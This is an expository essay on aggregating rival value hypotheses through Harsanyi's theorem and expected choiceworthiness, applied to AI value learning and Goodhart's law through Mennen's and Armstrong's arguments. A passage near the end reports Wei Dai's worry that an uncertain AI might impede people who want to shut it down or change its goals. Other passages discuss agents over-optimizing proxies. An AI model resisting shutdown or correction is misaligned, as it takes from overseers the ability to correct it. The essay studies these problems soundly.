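Moral philosophers call this rule "maximize expected choiceworthiness", where choiceworthiness is how much a moral theory favours an option, whether for its results or because it is the right thing to do. Tarsney, a philosopher at Oxford, calls the rule the paradigm way of combining rival moral theories. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord devote the second chapter of *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) to it. In separate chapters, they use methods modelled on voting for theories that only rank options and for theories whose numbers have no common unit. The expectation argument is therefore strongest when every theory assigns options numbers that can be compared across theories.

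### Hypotheses in the place of people

The other argument applies Harsanyi's theorem with value hypotheses as the components. The case for Pareto indifference looks stronger here than for people. If two lotteries are equally good under every hypothesis the agent takes seriously, a preference between them would have to rest on something the agent is sure has no value. A list of rival hypotheses is supposed to contain everything the agent thinks might matter, whereas Hänni suspects that some wholes have preferences that none of their parts have. He thinks a human mind made up of smaller agents is a likely example.

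This argument does not use credences, so it also covers an agent that does not regard itself as uncertain. For example, the theorem applies to a charity that has two aims in its charter and no doubt about either. *A fungibility theorem*, a 2013 post on the rationality forum LessWrong, applies a result of this kind to one person's several values. The post presents the result as a reason to maximize, and contrasts it with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which only describes agents that already obey the axioms.

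As in Coulhon and Mongin's proof, each available lottery can be treated as a point whose coordinates are its expected utilities under the agent's different values, and these points form a convex set. Suppose the agent picks a lottery that no other lottery beats on every coordinate. A flat surface then passes through that point with the whole set on one side, and the direction perpendicular to the surface gives non-negative weights for which the chosen lottery has the highest weighted sum. So if an agent avoids lotteries that are worse than another by all of the agent's values, its choice on that occasion maximizes some weighted sum of expected utilities.

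Because the result is this general, the weights need not be credences. An agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 that maximizes 0.3u₁ + 0.7u₂ satisfies every premise. The weighted-sum form can also constrain the agent very little by itself. As Peitler and Schlag point out, if the components are diverse enough, every ranking that obeys the axioms can be represented by some weighted sum of them. In the example of the two programmes, suppose the agent adds a third hypothesis, with utility u₃, on which only joint success has value. The product rule, which violated Pareto indifference when there were two hypotheses, is now the weighted sum with weights 0, 0 and 1. The larger of the two original utilities is u₁ + u₂ − u₃, so only a stronger Pareto condition that excludes the negative weight can rule out maximizing it.

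Riedener's theorem includes credences from the start. His lotteries run over pairs of a hypothesis and an outcome, such as "animal pain counts fully, and the donkey suffers". He assumes that the overall ranking of these lotteries, made in light of one's uncertainty, satisfies the axioms, that each hypothesis's own ranking does too, and that strong Pareto holds whenever two lotteries involve the same credences. It follows that a single function of hypothesis and outcome jointly represents all the rankings, and that the overall ranking orders lotteries by that function's expected value, with the credences as weights. The judgements in the overall ranking also determine the common unit.

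That ranking must cover some strange lotteries, such as one that helps a donkey if animal pain counts fully and helps a person if it does not. No ordinary act does this, so Riedener imagines a trustworthy demon who knows the true theory and builds a button that does. He argues that a good account should cover the case because it is conceivable. The ranking must also compare lotteries that involve different credences, though nobody ever chooses between credences. A sceptic could reasonably say that we have no firm judgements about such cases on which to base the theorem's assumptions.

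### The average as a single utility function

The weighted average p₁u₁ + … + pₘuₘ is itself a utility function. If the agent with the two programmes keeps its credences fixed at 0.6 and 0.4, it ranks every lottery in exactly the same way as an agent that is certain of its values and cares about pain relief and wild places in the ratio 6 to 4. An observer could not tell the two agents apart by their choices between lotteries.

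The two agents differ if the uncertain one can learn. Suppose it can fund only one programme, which is sure to succeed, and may first ask someone who knows which hypothesis is right. Without asking, it funds pain relief, for an expected utility of 0.6. If it asks, it will fund the right programme and get 1, so it would give up as much as 0.4 in expected utility for the answer. The agent without doubts would give up nothing, because its utility function does not depend on which hypothesis is right. An uncertain agent therefore has a reason to ask questions until the evidence runs out or its designers freeze its credences.

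From then on, strongly optimizing the average has the same problem as strongly optimizing any single proxy, a measure that stands in for what somebody really wants. An agent that searches a great many options for the highest score tends to find ones that score well without serving the real goal. Suppose hypothesis 2 mistakenly gives a utility of 50 to some bizarre outcome, while every ordinary outcome lies between 0 and 1 under both hypotheses. Even if the bizarre outcome is worthless under hypothesis 1, its average is 0.4 × 50 = 20, higher than that of any ordinary outcome. An agent with a dozen familiar options will never come across it, but one that searches billions might.

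Averaging gives some protection. If hypothesis 1 gives the bizarre outcome −40, the average is −24 + 20 = −4, and the agent does not choose it. But the protection depends on how large the objection is, and averaging cannot correct an omission that the hypotheses share. If a third use of the 100 units matters and neither hypothesis mentions it, it gets nothing, whatever the credences are. Even without any mistake, maximizing the average of linear hypotheses can put the whole resource into one use. Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* describes a donor with a similar 60–40 split between global health and future generations, and contrasts the intuitive appeal of donating in those proportions with what existing theories recommend.

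The same identity holds in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. A policy is the system's rule for choosing actions. Suppose its designers are unsure which of several reward functions R₁ to Rₘ captures what they want. At the start of each training episode they draw one at random, with probabilities p₁ to pₘ, and do not reveal which. Because the system cannot tell which function is in force, its behaviour is the same under all of them. A policy's expected total reward is therefore

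p₁E[ΣR₁] + … + pₘE[ΣRₘ] = E[Σ(p₁R₁ + … + pₘRₘ)],

where Σ adds up the rewards over the steps of an episode. The right-hand side is the policy's expected total under one fixed reward function, the mean. Every policy scores the same in both set-ups, so the same policies are best.

For example, a robot can open one of two doors. It earns 1 for opening the red door under R₁ or the blue door under R₂. If R₁ is drawn with probability 0.6 and R₂ with probability 0.4, the best policy is always to open the red door, as it would be with a fixed reward of 0.6 for red and 0.4 for blue. The random draws make the training signal noisier but don't change the goal. If the robot could see its rewards and had time for a second door, it could open the red door first and, if that earned nothing, open the blue one. The identity would then fail, for the same reason that the agent with credences could gain by asking.

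### Mennen's argument and the replies to it

*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* (Mennen 2013) applies the theorem to the design of a powerful AI. CEV is coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that such an AI should act on what humanity would want on reflection. In place of Pareto indifference, Mennen assumes weak Pareto and at least one pair of options on which everyone agrees. It follows that an AI that maximizes anything other than a weighted sum of people's utilities can choose an option that everyone rejects.

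One reader answered that the mere possibility of a bad choice isn't decisive, and asked how likely it was and how much harm it would do. Mennen replied that the designers of such an AI would be tempted to add an exception, so that it always does what is best for everyone when such an option exists. The exception looks like an improvement, but an AI with it no longer obeys the axioms. The original design was therefore worse than one that is irrational by the designers' own standard. This is a good reply to people who want both the axioms and some other rule, but not to someone who was already willing to drop the axioms.

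Mennen also considered an AI with preferences about matters on which everyone is indifferent. He conceded that a weak preference of this kind does no harm, but a strong one will sometimes outweigh what everyone wants. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) makes the concession precise by proving that if the Pareto conditions nearly hold, the combined utility function is nearly a weighted sum.

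The projection proof gives a simple approximate version of the theorem. Suppose that when two lotteries tie under every component, their expected values under W never differ by more than δ. Let w be the remainder, the part of W that no weighted sum can reproduce. Scaling the positive entries of w to add up to 1 gives one lottery, and doing the same with the absolute values of the negative entries gives another. These lotteries tie under every component, but their expected values under W differ by at least twice the average absolute value of w's entries, so that average is at most δ/2. For the product rule, the lotteries are the two coin tosses over the programmes. Their expected values differ by 0.5, and the product differs from its nearest weighted sum by exactly 0.25 on every outcome.

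Mennen's most contentious claim is that equality is good only because people are averse to risk, which their utility functions already include. If two people's utilities are the square roots of their shares, an even division gives a total of about 1.41 and giving everything to one person gives 1, so the sum already favours the even division. Adding a term for equality can make everyone worse off in expectation. Suppose an AI maximizes W, which is u₁ + u₂ minus half the gap between them. A coin toss that gives one person a utility of 1 and the other 0 is worth 0.5, while a 30 per cent chance that both get 1, and otherwise both get 0, is worth 0.6. The AI would choose the second option, even though it lowers each person's chance of getting 1 from 50 to 30 per cent. This does not show that equality has no value beyond people's aversion to risk, and an egalitarian may think the loss worth accepting.

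Commenters questioned the premises. One wrote that people who dislike a theorem's conclusion should be asked which premise they reject, not told that mathematics settles the matter. The same commenter pointed out that Mennen had assumed, without stating it, a fixed set of people with fixed preferences. If the AI served whoever was alive when it started, people would have a motive to produce others who share their values or, as another reader added, to kill those who don't. An agent unsure of its values has a milder version of this problem. If it gave every hypothesis on its list equal weight, anyone could steer it by adding near-copies of a favourite. Weighting hypotheses by credence is safer, because the copies have to split the original's credence.

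Another question was about parliamentary models of moral uncertainty, associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which delegates for each moral theory bargain over what to do. Mennen guessed that such a parliament would break the axioms and might not even choose consistently between the same two options. A reader pointed out that if no alternative improves on the parliament's choice under every theory, some weighted sum would also have selected it. But the parliament need not calculate that sum to make its choice, and the weights implicit in its choices may change from one to the next. It also has a practical advantage, since the delegates only need to make decisions and nobody has to write their theories down as utility functions.

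An example from the same discussion suggests how changing weights can leave every party worse off in expectation. Under outcome A, one party gets 0 and the other 4, under B each gets 1, and under C the first gets 4 and the second 0. The agent is equally likely to face a choice between A and B or between B and C. A rule that maximizes the lower of the two utilities picks B each time, so each party expects 1. The plain sum picks A in the first case and C in the second, so each party expects 2. Before they know which choice will come up, both parties prefer the sum. The argument does not assume that the agent itself obeys the axioms, which perhaps makes it the best in the thread. It does rely on judging the rule in advance, because once the choice is between A and B, the sum gives the first party nothing.

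A reader interested in bargaining raised a harder case. One agent wants 90 per cent of the universe made into paperclips, and another wants 90 per cent made into staples. If they fight, each has a 30 per cent chance of winning. An AI that must leave neither worse off in expectation has to prefer a 50–50 lottery to certain paperclips or certain staples, but no weighted sum of their utilities ranks the lottery above both. One answer was to toss the coin first and then build an AI with whichever weights the coin selects, so that each side has a 50 per cent chance before the toss. The reader thought this technically worked, but that the resulting AI would not embody what the two agents had jointly wanted.

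### Later use in AI alignment

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe Harsanyi's theorem as the usual technical argument for aligning AI systems with people's aggregate preferences. They dispute the theorem's premises and its use, but not its proof. They argue that people's preferences may be incomplete and that rational agents need not obey the expected-utility axioms. They also distinguish the standard from the procedure for meeting it, since someone who accepts Harsanyi's sum as the ideal might still get closer to it by using a different rule to combine the data that developers actually have.

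Such data can be the wrong kind to add together. If users are asked whether they would enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted short stories, most may say yes. Their answers are evidence about their own enjoyment, not about whether the model should write the stories all things considered. On that second question, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues might give copyright holders a veto. An agent with several hypotheses about its values could make a similar mistake by adding functions that measure somebody's welfare to functions that measure overall goodness.

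They also raise objections that apply to governing people but much less to an agent unsure of its own values. They argue that a single AI optimizing everyone's preferences would face the computational burden of central planning, and that no developer has an incentive to build an impartial one. They would rather align many different systems with norms that the affected people negotiate, as self-driving cars follow the rules of the road.

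The theorem is still used. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a language model's answers, and developers fit a reward function to the comparisons and train the model to score highly on it. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) cites Harsanyi to justify a reward that adds up users' utilities, but common practice may not produce such a sum. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a 2024 proof showed that pooling everyone's comparisons amounts to the Borda count, a voting rule that scores options by their places in each voter's ranking. Suppose 60 per cent of people value answer X at 1 and answer Y at 0.9, and the rest value X at 0 and Y at 1. Y has the higher average, 0.94 to 0.6, but if people always pick the answer they like better, X wins the comparisons by 60 to 40.

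### Moral theories without a utility function

Every version of the argument needs each hypothesis to assign numerical values to outcomes. Hänni suggests that some moral theories based on duties or particular virtues may not do this. For example, the continuity axiom implies that some lottery between the best outcome and a lie is exactly as good as losing ten dollars. Under an absolute ban on lying, any chance of a lie is worse than losing ten dollars, so no utility function represents the ban. If we instead give a lie a utility of minus infinity, any nonzero credence in the ban gives every option with some risk of a lie an average of minus infinity, and the agent can't rank those options against each other.

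Marginal Revolution's *The difficulty of cross-theoretical aggregation* (2015) raises the question of whether a Kantian theory held with 7 per cent credence should prevail because its recommendation is absolute. According to the post, less absolute theories probably don't fare much better, since, unlike basketball statistics, they have no shared points to add up.

Defenders of the weighted average can reply that a duty may have a large but finite weight. They would include who lied in the description of each outcome and have the ban on lying assign a lie a value of, say, −1,000. With credence 0.07 in the ban, a lie lowers the average by 70. If the other hypotheses, with credence 0.93, count only the benefit, the agent will lie for a benefit above about 75. Many people who believe in duties accept that they can be overridden when enough is at stake, but a finite weight does not represent the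 view of someone who thinks the ban has no exceptions.

Expected choiceworthiness avoids part of the difficulty because it assigns numbers to options directly, without requiring a ranking of outcomes, but it still needs those numbers. Côté (2023), in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*, argues that on very undemanding definitions of a moral theory, the expectation is undefined. He also argues that any theory of choice under moral uncertainty must then produce pathological results, so on his account giving up the average would not solve the problem.

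Riedener defends the weighted average only for theories of value that satisfy his axioms, because he grants that we can't be certain the others are false. He considers this range of theories large enough to be interesting. An agent with credence 0.9 in hypotheses that have utility functions and 0.1 in an absolute ban can use the theorem to combine the first group, but it then needs some other way to weigh the result against the ban.

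When designers write the hypotheses as reward functions, every candidate is numerical from the start, and the problem becomes whether they have left out something that a reward function could not express. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of preferences that extend over time, because a standard reward function scores each step by the current state and action, regardless of what came before.

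## Why linear hypotheses give everything to one use and concave ones divide

When every hypothesis has a utility function, maximizing the weighted average is an ordinary maximization problem, which we can solve exactly for the agent with 100 units to divide between A and B. Let x be the number of units that go to A, which leaves 100 − x for B. To simplify the arithmetic, we run utility from 0 to 100 under each hypothesis instead of from 0 to 1, so that under a linear hypothesis it equals the number of units received. Changing both scales in the same way does not affect the best division.

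If both hypotheses are linear, the sum is 0.6x + 0.4(100 − x), or 40 + 0.2x, which is largest at x = 100, so A gets everything. A best choice that gives the whole resource to one use is called a corner solution. Moving one unit from B to A gains 0.6 and loses 0.4 however many units the agent has already moved, so if moving one unit is worthwhile, moving all of them is too. A credence of 0.51 in hypothesis 1 has the same result, because 49 + 0.02x is also largest at x = 100. If the credences are equal, every division totals 50, and the agent may choose any of them. But a change in the credence in hypothesis 1 from 0.499 to 0.501 moves all 100 units from B to A.

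Suppose instead that utility under each hypothesis is ten times the square root of the units received, which also runs from 0 to 100. The sum becomes 6√x + 4√(100 − x). If the agent starts with everything in A and moves one unit to B, it gains 4 and loses only about 0.3, so giving everything to A is no longer best.

Marginal utility, written u′, is the utility that a further small amount adds, per unit. When the agent moves a tiny amount from B to A, the sum gains 0.6u₁′(x) per unit moved and loses 0.4u₂′(100 − x). If the gain is larger than the loss, the agent should move more, and if it is smaller, the agent should move some back. So at the best division that leaves something for both uses, gain and loss are equal:

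p₁u₁′(x) = p₂u₂′(100 − x).

The marginal utility of 10√x is 5/√x, so the condition here is 3/√x = 2/√(100 − x). Squaring both sides gives 9(100 − x) = 4x, so x = 900/13, or about 69. A and B receive units in proportion to the squares of the credences, 0.36 to 0.16. A credence of 0.51 would give A 52 units, and raising the credence from 0.499 to 0.501 would move less than half a unit to A.

An agent with concave hypotheses can also give everything to A, if the last unit for A is still worth at least as much, weighted by credence, as the first unit for B. Suppose that under each hypothesis marginal utility falls steadily from 1 for the first unit to ½ for the hundredth. An agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 gives A 80 of its 100 units. With a credence of ⅔ or more in hypothesis 1, it gives A everything, because ⅔ × ½ already equals ⅓ × 1. With square-root utilities the agent always gives B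 something, because marginal utility grows without limit as B's share approaches zero. That share can still be negligible. With a credence of 0.01 in hypothesis 2, B gets about a hundredth of a unit.

If later units do more good than earlier ones, the marginal condition can pick out the worst division. With utility x²/100 under each hypothesis, it holds at x = 40, where the sum is only 24, while giving everything to A yields 60. Logarithmic utility gives exactly the 60/40 division that many people find natural. If units beyond the fiftieth add nothing under a hypothesis, the other 50 are free for the other use. If anything less than 70 units is useless under a hypothesis, the agent has reason to give that use at least 70 or none.

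Only one hypothesis needs to be concave for the agent to divide the resource. If utility is 10√x for A and linear for B, the weighted sum is 6√x + 0.4(100 − x). This is largest when 3/√x = 0.4, so √x = 7.5 and x = 56.25. The table gives the result for each combination and what the agent achieves if each hypothesis is right.

| Utility from A | Utility from B | Best division, A to B | Utility under hypothesis 1 | Utility under hypothesis 2 |
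|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear | 100 to 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Square root | Square root | 69.2 to 30.8 | 83.2 | 55.5 |
| Square root | Linear | 56.25 to 43.75 | 75 | 43.75 |
| Linear | Square root | 88.9 to 11.1 | 88.9 | 33.3 |

### Curved options and the frontier

Even if both hypotheses are linear, the agent can do best by dividing its resources when each use has diminishing returns. Suppose the 100 units are money, which can buy an amount a of pain relief and an amount b of protection for wild places, and both hypotheses are linear in these amounts. The agent pays for the cheapest cases first, so m units of money buy 10√m units of relief or of protection. The agent can therefore achieve any combination with a² + b² at most 100². The sum 0.6a + 0.4b is largest at about a = 83 and b = 55.

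The agent reached the same two utilities with square-root hypotheses, and plotting the options shows why. Each option is a point, with its utility under hypothesis 1 on the horizontal axis and under hypothesis 2 on the vertical axis. The frontier is the outer edge of these points, where any option that is better under one hypothesis is worse under the other. With square-root hypotheses and a fixed budget, the frontier is a quarter circle from (100, 0) to (0, 100). Linear hypotheses give the same quarter circle when the money has diminishing effects.

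All points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. If the credences are 0.6 and 0.4, the line drops by 1.5 for every step of 1 to the right. The best option is the last attainable point the line touches as it slides outwards. On the quarter circle, that point is about (83, 55). When both the hypotheses and the options are linear, the frontier is a straight line that drops by 1 for every step of 1, so the last point of contact is its end at (100, 0). If the credences are equal, the two lines are parallel and every point on the frontier is equally good.

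An agent that maximizes the sum chooses a point on the frontier. Both the hypotheses and the available options affect the frontier's shape, which determines whether that point is a compromise. If the frontier bends inwards, as it does when projects are useless until fully funded, the agent can reach the straight line between two options by tossing a coin to choose between them, but it has no reason to prefer the toss to the better option.

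The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, draws the same contrast between a rounded frontier, where small errors in the weights have small effects, and a flat one, where small errors can move the outcome all the way to one end. A reader on LessWrong added that real frontiers probably have stretches of both kinds, in which case the agent may heavily favour one use without ever dropping the other.

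### Goods that serve both hypotheses

In Armstrong's example, a robot moves between squares and earns a reward for each turn it spends on one of them. Under the left reward function, the left square gives 1 and the right square gives 0. Under the right reward function, these are reversed. Armstrong then adds a square that gives 0.7 under the left function and 0.5 under the right. With credences of 0.6 in the left function and 0.4 in the right, the new square is worth 0.42 + 0.2 = 0.62 per turn and the left square is worth 0.6. The robot therefore chooses this compromise even though its rewards are linear, whereas a robot that followed only the more likely reward function would stay on the left square. The first robot would return to the left square if its credence in the left function rose above 0.625.

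Interactions between hypotheses can also make matters worse. If Armstrong instead adds a square that scores 1.5 under the left reward and −0.1 under the right, the robot goes there, although standing still would score higher under the right reward. He expects this to happen more often when hypotheses directly oppose each other, as when one aims to keep people happy and the other counts only the reduction of suffering, than when they only compete for resources.

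An AI won't necessarily compromise when one object can serve both hypotheses, either. A discussion under *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), a reply to Armstrong, describes an AI that thinks it equally likely that it should make paperclips or staples. It might make "stapleclips" that work as both, but if each one needs more than twice the material of a single-purpose object, the AI does better on average by making only paperclips or only staples.

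Describing the options more finely sometimes reveals one that serves both people. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) gives the example of an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange. If they can only divide the fruit or fight over it, any gain for one is a loss for the other. But the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so giving each the part they want is better for both than what they first had in mind. On the graph, this division is a point beyond the straight frontier they thought they faced.

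London and Mohseni prove a version of this for a single agent that can "refine" an option by distinguishing two ways of carrying it out. They assume that the agent's present valuation equals the valuation it expects after refinement, and that it thinks the two ways may differ in value. Suppose an agent values an even division at 50, but on reflection might find that one way of making it is worth 70 and the other 30. The average is still 50, but the agent can now choose the way worth 70. They conclude that refining one's values before acting has strictly positive expected utility under broad conditions. In practice the gain has to exceed what is lost by delaying, and it has to be large enough to change the decision. If an agent can get 80 elsewhere, refining an option worth 50 helps only if one way of carrying it out might be worth more than 80.

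A hypothesis may also assign value to having both goods. Suppose an agent divides 100 units between A and B, with credence 0.5 in a hypothesis whose utility equals the amount of A, 0.3 in one whose utility equals the amount of B, and 0.2 in one whose utility is twice the smaller amount. Giving everything to A yields 50, while an even division yields 25 + 15 + 20 = 60, the maximum. A credence of 0.2 in the importance of balance is enough to change the best allocation from all A to an even split, though the combined utility is still a weighted sum.

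Easy precautions have a similar effect. Armstrong's *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (2019) describes a robot that loses 1 point for each turn before it reaches a goal and 10 points for crushing any object people care about, but does not know which objects those are. If it thinks one object in six matters, it loses 10/6, or about 1.7, points on average by crushing one, so a one-turn detour is worthwhile. At one in twelve, no detour is worthwhile, and at one in three, a detour of up to three turns is. In Armstrong's grid, the robot that assumes one in six takes nine turns and crushes two objects. Its penalties are all linear, and it compromises because it can avoid some of the objects with short detours.

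### Keeping options open

All these calculations assume that the agent's credences will not change. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in a comment on Armstrong's post that Armstrong's robot also cannot learn about the true reward.

An agent that expects to learn may divide its resource now even if both hypotheses are linear. Suppose the wild places will vanish this year unless 10 of the 100 units go to protecting them, and that next year the agent will find out which hypothesis is right. If it protects them, it can then put all of the other 90 units into whichever use turns out to matter, for a utility of 90 under hypothesis 1 and 100 under hypothesis 2. The weighted average is 94, against 60 if it lets the wild places go. Protecting them is better even if the agent has only a 6 per cent chance of learning which hypothesis is right.

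This makes early decisions look more balanced, but it doesn't determine the later ones. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* argues that an AI will give up only so much for further evidence about what people value. Once it stops gathering evidence, the shape of the frontier matters again.

### The price of concavity

Concave hypotheses lead the agent to divide resources, but they also make it averse to risk. With square-root utility under hypothesis 1, the agent prefers 30 sure units for A to a coin flip between 100 units and nothing.

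If each unit is one patient freed from pain, someone who holds hypothesis 1 may want the flip because they think every patient matters equally. The flip frees 50 patients on average and gives each of the 100 a 50 per cent chance of relief instead of 30 per cent. If designers added the square root only to secure a share for the wild places, the agent will still refuse the flip when the wild places are not at stake, so its first hypothesis is no longer the view they meant to include.

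The logarithm, which gives the 60/40 division, is more extreme. Its value at zero is minus infinity, so the agent prefers one sure unit for A to a 99.9 per cent chance of 100 units and a 0.1 per cent chance of none. Putting the curvature into the combining rule instead would leave each hypothesis unchanged but would violate one of the theorem's premises.

Diminishing effects of money don't have this drawback. The agent whose money buys 10√m units of relief prefers a sure 30 units of money to a coin flip between 100 and nothing, because the sure money frees more patients on average. If the same gamble is in patients instead of money, it takes the flip. This agent and one with square-root hypotheses have the same frontier of sure options and differ only in how they treat gambles. The difference also matters in practice, because designers can measure how fast the effects of spending fall off,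 whereas a concave hypothesis is a claim about what is valuable, and anyone who holds it should be willing to refuse the flip in patients.

Armstrong thinks that our ideal preferences are concave. He argues that a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is not as good as one with both, and that a universe without anyone like us is a failure, not merely the zero of a linear scale. More precisely, he expects that if two small changes to a world cancel out in value, making each a million times larger will typically leave the world much worse. Someone with such values would also refuse to stake all friendship on a gamble, so a concave utility function describes their values accurately, and the compromise follows from it without further sacrifice.

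### What a powerful agent loses at a corner

An agent that gives everything to one use achieves nothing if the favoured hypothesis is wrong. With linear hypotheses and credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the chance of this is 0.4. The weighted sum already includes this risk, and if the credences are accurate, taking it gives a better result on average. Out of 100 such agents with 100 units each, about 60 would be right, so an average of about 60 units would go to the use that matters. If each agent split its units 60/40 instead, the average would be 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52.

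Armstrong makes a related argument with his robot, which has credence 0.501 in the left reward and therefore goes to the left square and stays there forever. An agent that cares only about the right reward, and thinks that reward equally likely to turn out slightly more or slightly less probable than the left, would approve of a robot that pursues the likelier reward, because a robot that alternates wastes turns moving between the squares. The agent would object only after learning that the left reward was more probable, although the outcome seems a clear case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. In the 100-unit example, where dividing wastes nothing, such an agent would be indifferent between the corner and a 60/40 division.

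The argument assumes that the true reward is as likely to gain as to lose. Armstrong doubts that this holds for an AI learning human values. Designers' candidate rewards tend to be too simple, and a learning process that penalizes complexity will give the ideal reward a lower probability than unsuitable rivals. The ideal reward may also be missing from the list of candidates, and he thinks solving this problem is probably the most important task in the area.

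Whether an agent with concave hypotheses should divide its budget also depends on the budget's size relative to what others spend. Suppose that utility under each hypothesis is the square root of everything the world spends on its use, and that others have already given 10,000 units to each. Adding 100 units hardly changes the marginal utilities, so an agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 should give all 100 to A. It should keep giving only to A until it has given 12,500 units, at which point A has 22,500 and B has 10,000. With any smaller budget, it should choose exactly as an agent with two linear hypotheses would.

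An observer who has only seen such choices might reasonably model the utilities as linear. An AI with those linear utilities and a million units to spend would put them all into A, while the best allocation under the true functions gives about 304,000 to B. The approximation does no harm in a small agent, because others do the rest of the world's spending, but a powerful AI may be the only one spending.

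A comment under *All I know is Goodhart* (2019), another of Armstrong's posts, gives a simple case in which the error comes from leaving out a variable. True utility is x + 2y, but y has always been 10, so nobody has noticed that it matters, and the agent maximizes x. As x rises from 2 to 10, true utility rises from 22 to 30. Beyond that, each further unit of x uses up a unit of y, because both come from a common pool of 20 units. When x reaches 20 and y falls to 0, true utility is 20, less than the 22 it started at.

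Telling the agent that its measure may be wrong does not help by itself. In the same post, Armstrong shows that if every possible error is exactly as likely as its opposite, the errors cancel in the average, and the agent maximizes the measure as if it were perfect. Also telling the agent that maximizing the measure would be worse than some default policy does help, because it makes errors in one direction more likely than errors in the other. A reader replied that unless the agent knows something about the structure of the errors, it will find a different extreme policy, and Armstrong conceded that a single bit of information can't help much.

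His main remedy is to write diminishing returns into the hypotheses. After the robot has spent n turns on a square, its next turn there is worth 1/(log n + 1) instead of 1. If the robot also discounts future rewards, even slightly, its best policy is to return to both squares infinitely often, for any nonzero credences.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because returns can diminish so slowly that the robot takes a very long time to switch. If the credences are 0.9 and 0.1 and the logarithm is natural, the robot must take e⁸, or about 3,000, turns on the left before another is worth as little as a first turn on the right. With credences of 0.99 and 0.01 it must take e⁹⁸ turns, which at one turn per second is far longer than the age of the universe.

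*Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018) gives a larger example. An agent has a budget of 1,000 to invest in 1,005 variables, each of which rises with the square root of the investment. People care about five known variables and 100 of the others, but the agent does not know which 100. If it maximizes the average of the known five, it puts 200 into each and ignores the rest. If it maximizes the expected average of all 105 that matter, each unknown variable has a tenth the weight of a known one, and so gets a hundredth of the investment. Variables that take 40 times the investment to raise stay close to zero.

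Armstrong then sets the utility equal to the lowest value among the variables people care about. When only a few variables take more resources to raise, the agent mostly neglects them, on the chance that none of them matters. With 40 such variables, that chance is under 2 per cent, and the agent raises them all to the same level as the others. He considers this much closer to what we would want, but notes that the example supplies a complete list of candidate variables and that people would want more of any variable they care about.

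An AI in the real world would also have to classify each variable correctly. *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021) distinguishes variables with roughly linear value, those that are necessary, such as the existence of conscious minds, and those that are disastrous below zero, such as suffering. An AI that treats a necessary variable as linear may give it up entirely for more of something else. Misjudging how many variables in a class matter does less damage, because it only multiplies parts of the utility by constants.

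*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* questions whether credence in a hypothesis is enough to protect what has value under it. A weight sets the rate at which the agent trades value under one hypothesis against value under the others, and does not reserve a share of the resources for that hypothesis. A hypothesis with a weight below one half may get nothing if the others gain enough from the same option. For example, if an agent has credence 0.4 in a hypothesis on which value is linear in A, and 0.3 in each of two hypotheses on which only B has value, all 100 units go to B because the credences favoring B add up to 0.6, even though the hypothesis favoring A is the most likely of the three.

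Armstrong replied that this is true only if the correct utility is roughly linear in resources. If utility falls steeply when some key variable is lost, the agent will avoid most of that loss. By the end, the two partly agreed that extra assumptions about people's values are necessary. The post itself suggests that plausible hypotheses will overlap a good deal, since they all have to fit the same evidence about people.

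Differences in curvature create a further difficulty as resources grow. In the table's third row, hypothesis 1 is a square root and hypothesis 2 is linear, and A gets 56.25 units. That number is the solution to 3/√x = 0.4, which does not depend on the size of the budget. If the agent has 10,000 units and the utility functions stay the same, A still gets 56.25 and B gets the other 9,943.75, even though hypothesis 2 has the lower credence. One of Armstrong's readers worried that hypotheses with slowly diminishing returns would dominate the average in this way. Armstrong's answer was to rescale the utilities. If each again runs from zero to the size of the budget, A's share returns to 56 per cent, but choosing this scale over another requires a reason.

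Commenting on Armstrong's post about the robot and the objects, Wei Dai raised the opposite worry. An AI that stays permanently unsure will spend resources on values people might have but do not, and over a whole universe the waste could be astronomical. Dai added that such an AI might impede people's efforts to work out their real values, since people who had done so would want to shut it down or change its goals. He thought most of the safety would then have to come from being able to shut the AI down. Armstrong replied that he could accept a known loss to avoid the likely failure of maximizing the wrong thing, especially since he believes that human values have diminishing returns in resources. If utility is the square root of resources under both hypotheses, the loss is moderate. Compared with giving everything to hypothesis 1, a 69–31 split loses 17 of 100 possible units of utility if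 hypothesis 1 is right and gains 55 if hypothesis 2 is right.

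## The view that the combining rule should favour balanced outcomes

An agent that wants a compromise can keep the utility function under each hypothesis linear and use a curved combining rule. For each outcome, it combines the utilities under its hypotheses into a single number, using a formula that rewards balance, and it ranks lotteries by the expected value of that number. These rules are ex post because they apply the formula to each possible final outcome of a lottery. Three common formulas are the sum of a concave function of each utility, the smallest utility, and the product of the utilities.

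Philosophers worked out the first of these for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) defines prioritarianism as the view that the value of an outcome is the sum of g(w) over everybody, where w is a person's well-being and g is an increasing, strictly concave function. A gain therefore counts for more the worse off its recipient is. The philosopher Derek Parfit made the view well known in a 1991 lecture that used an example from Thomas Nagel. A parent with one healthy child and one sick child can move to the city, where the sick child can get treatment, or to a suburb that suits the healthy child better. In the city, the healthy child would have well-being 20 and the sick child 10. In the suburb, the healthy child would have 25 and the sick child 9.

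The suburb has the higher sum, 34 to 30, and the city has the higher minimum, 10 to 9. The suburb also has the higher product and the higher sum of square roots, 8 to 7.63. A prioritarian who thinks the parent should choose the city needs a more sharply curved function, such as −1/w. Prioritarianism is therefore a family of rules that differ in how much total well-being they give up to help the worse off.

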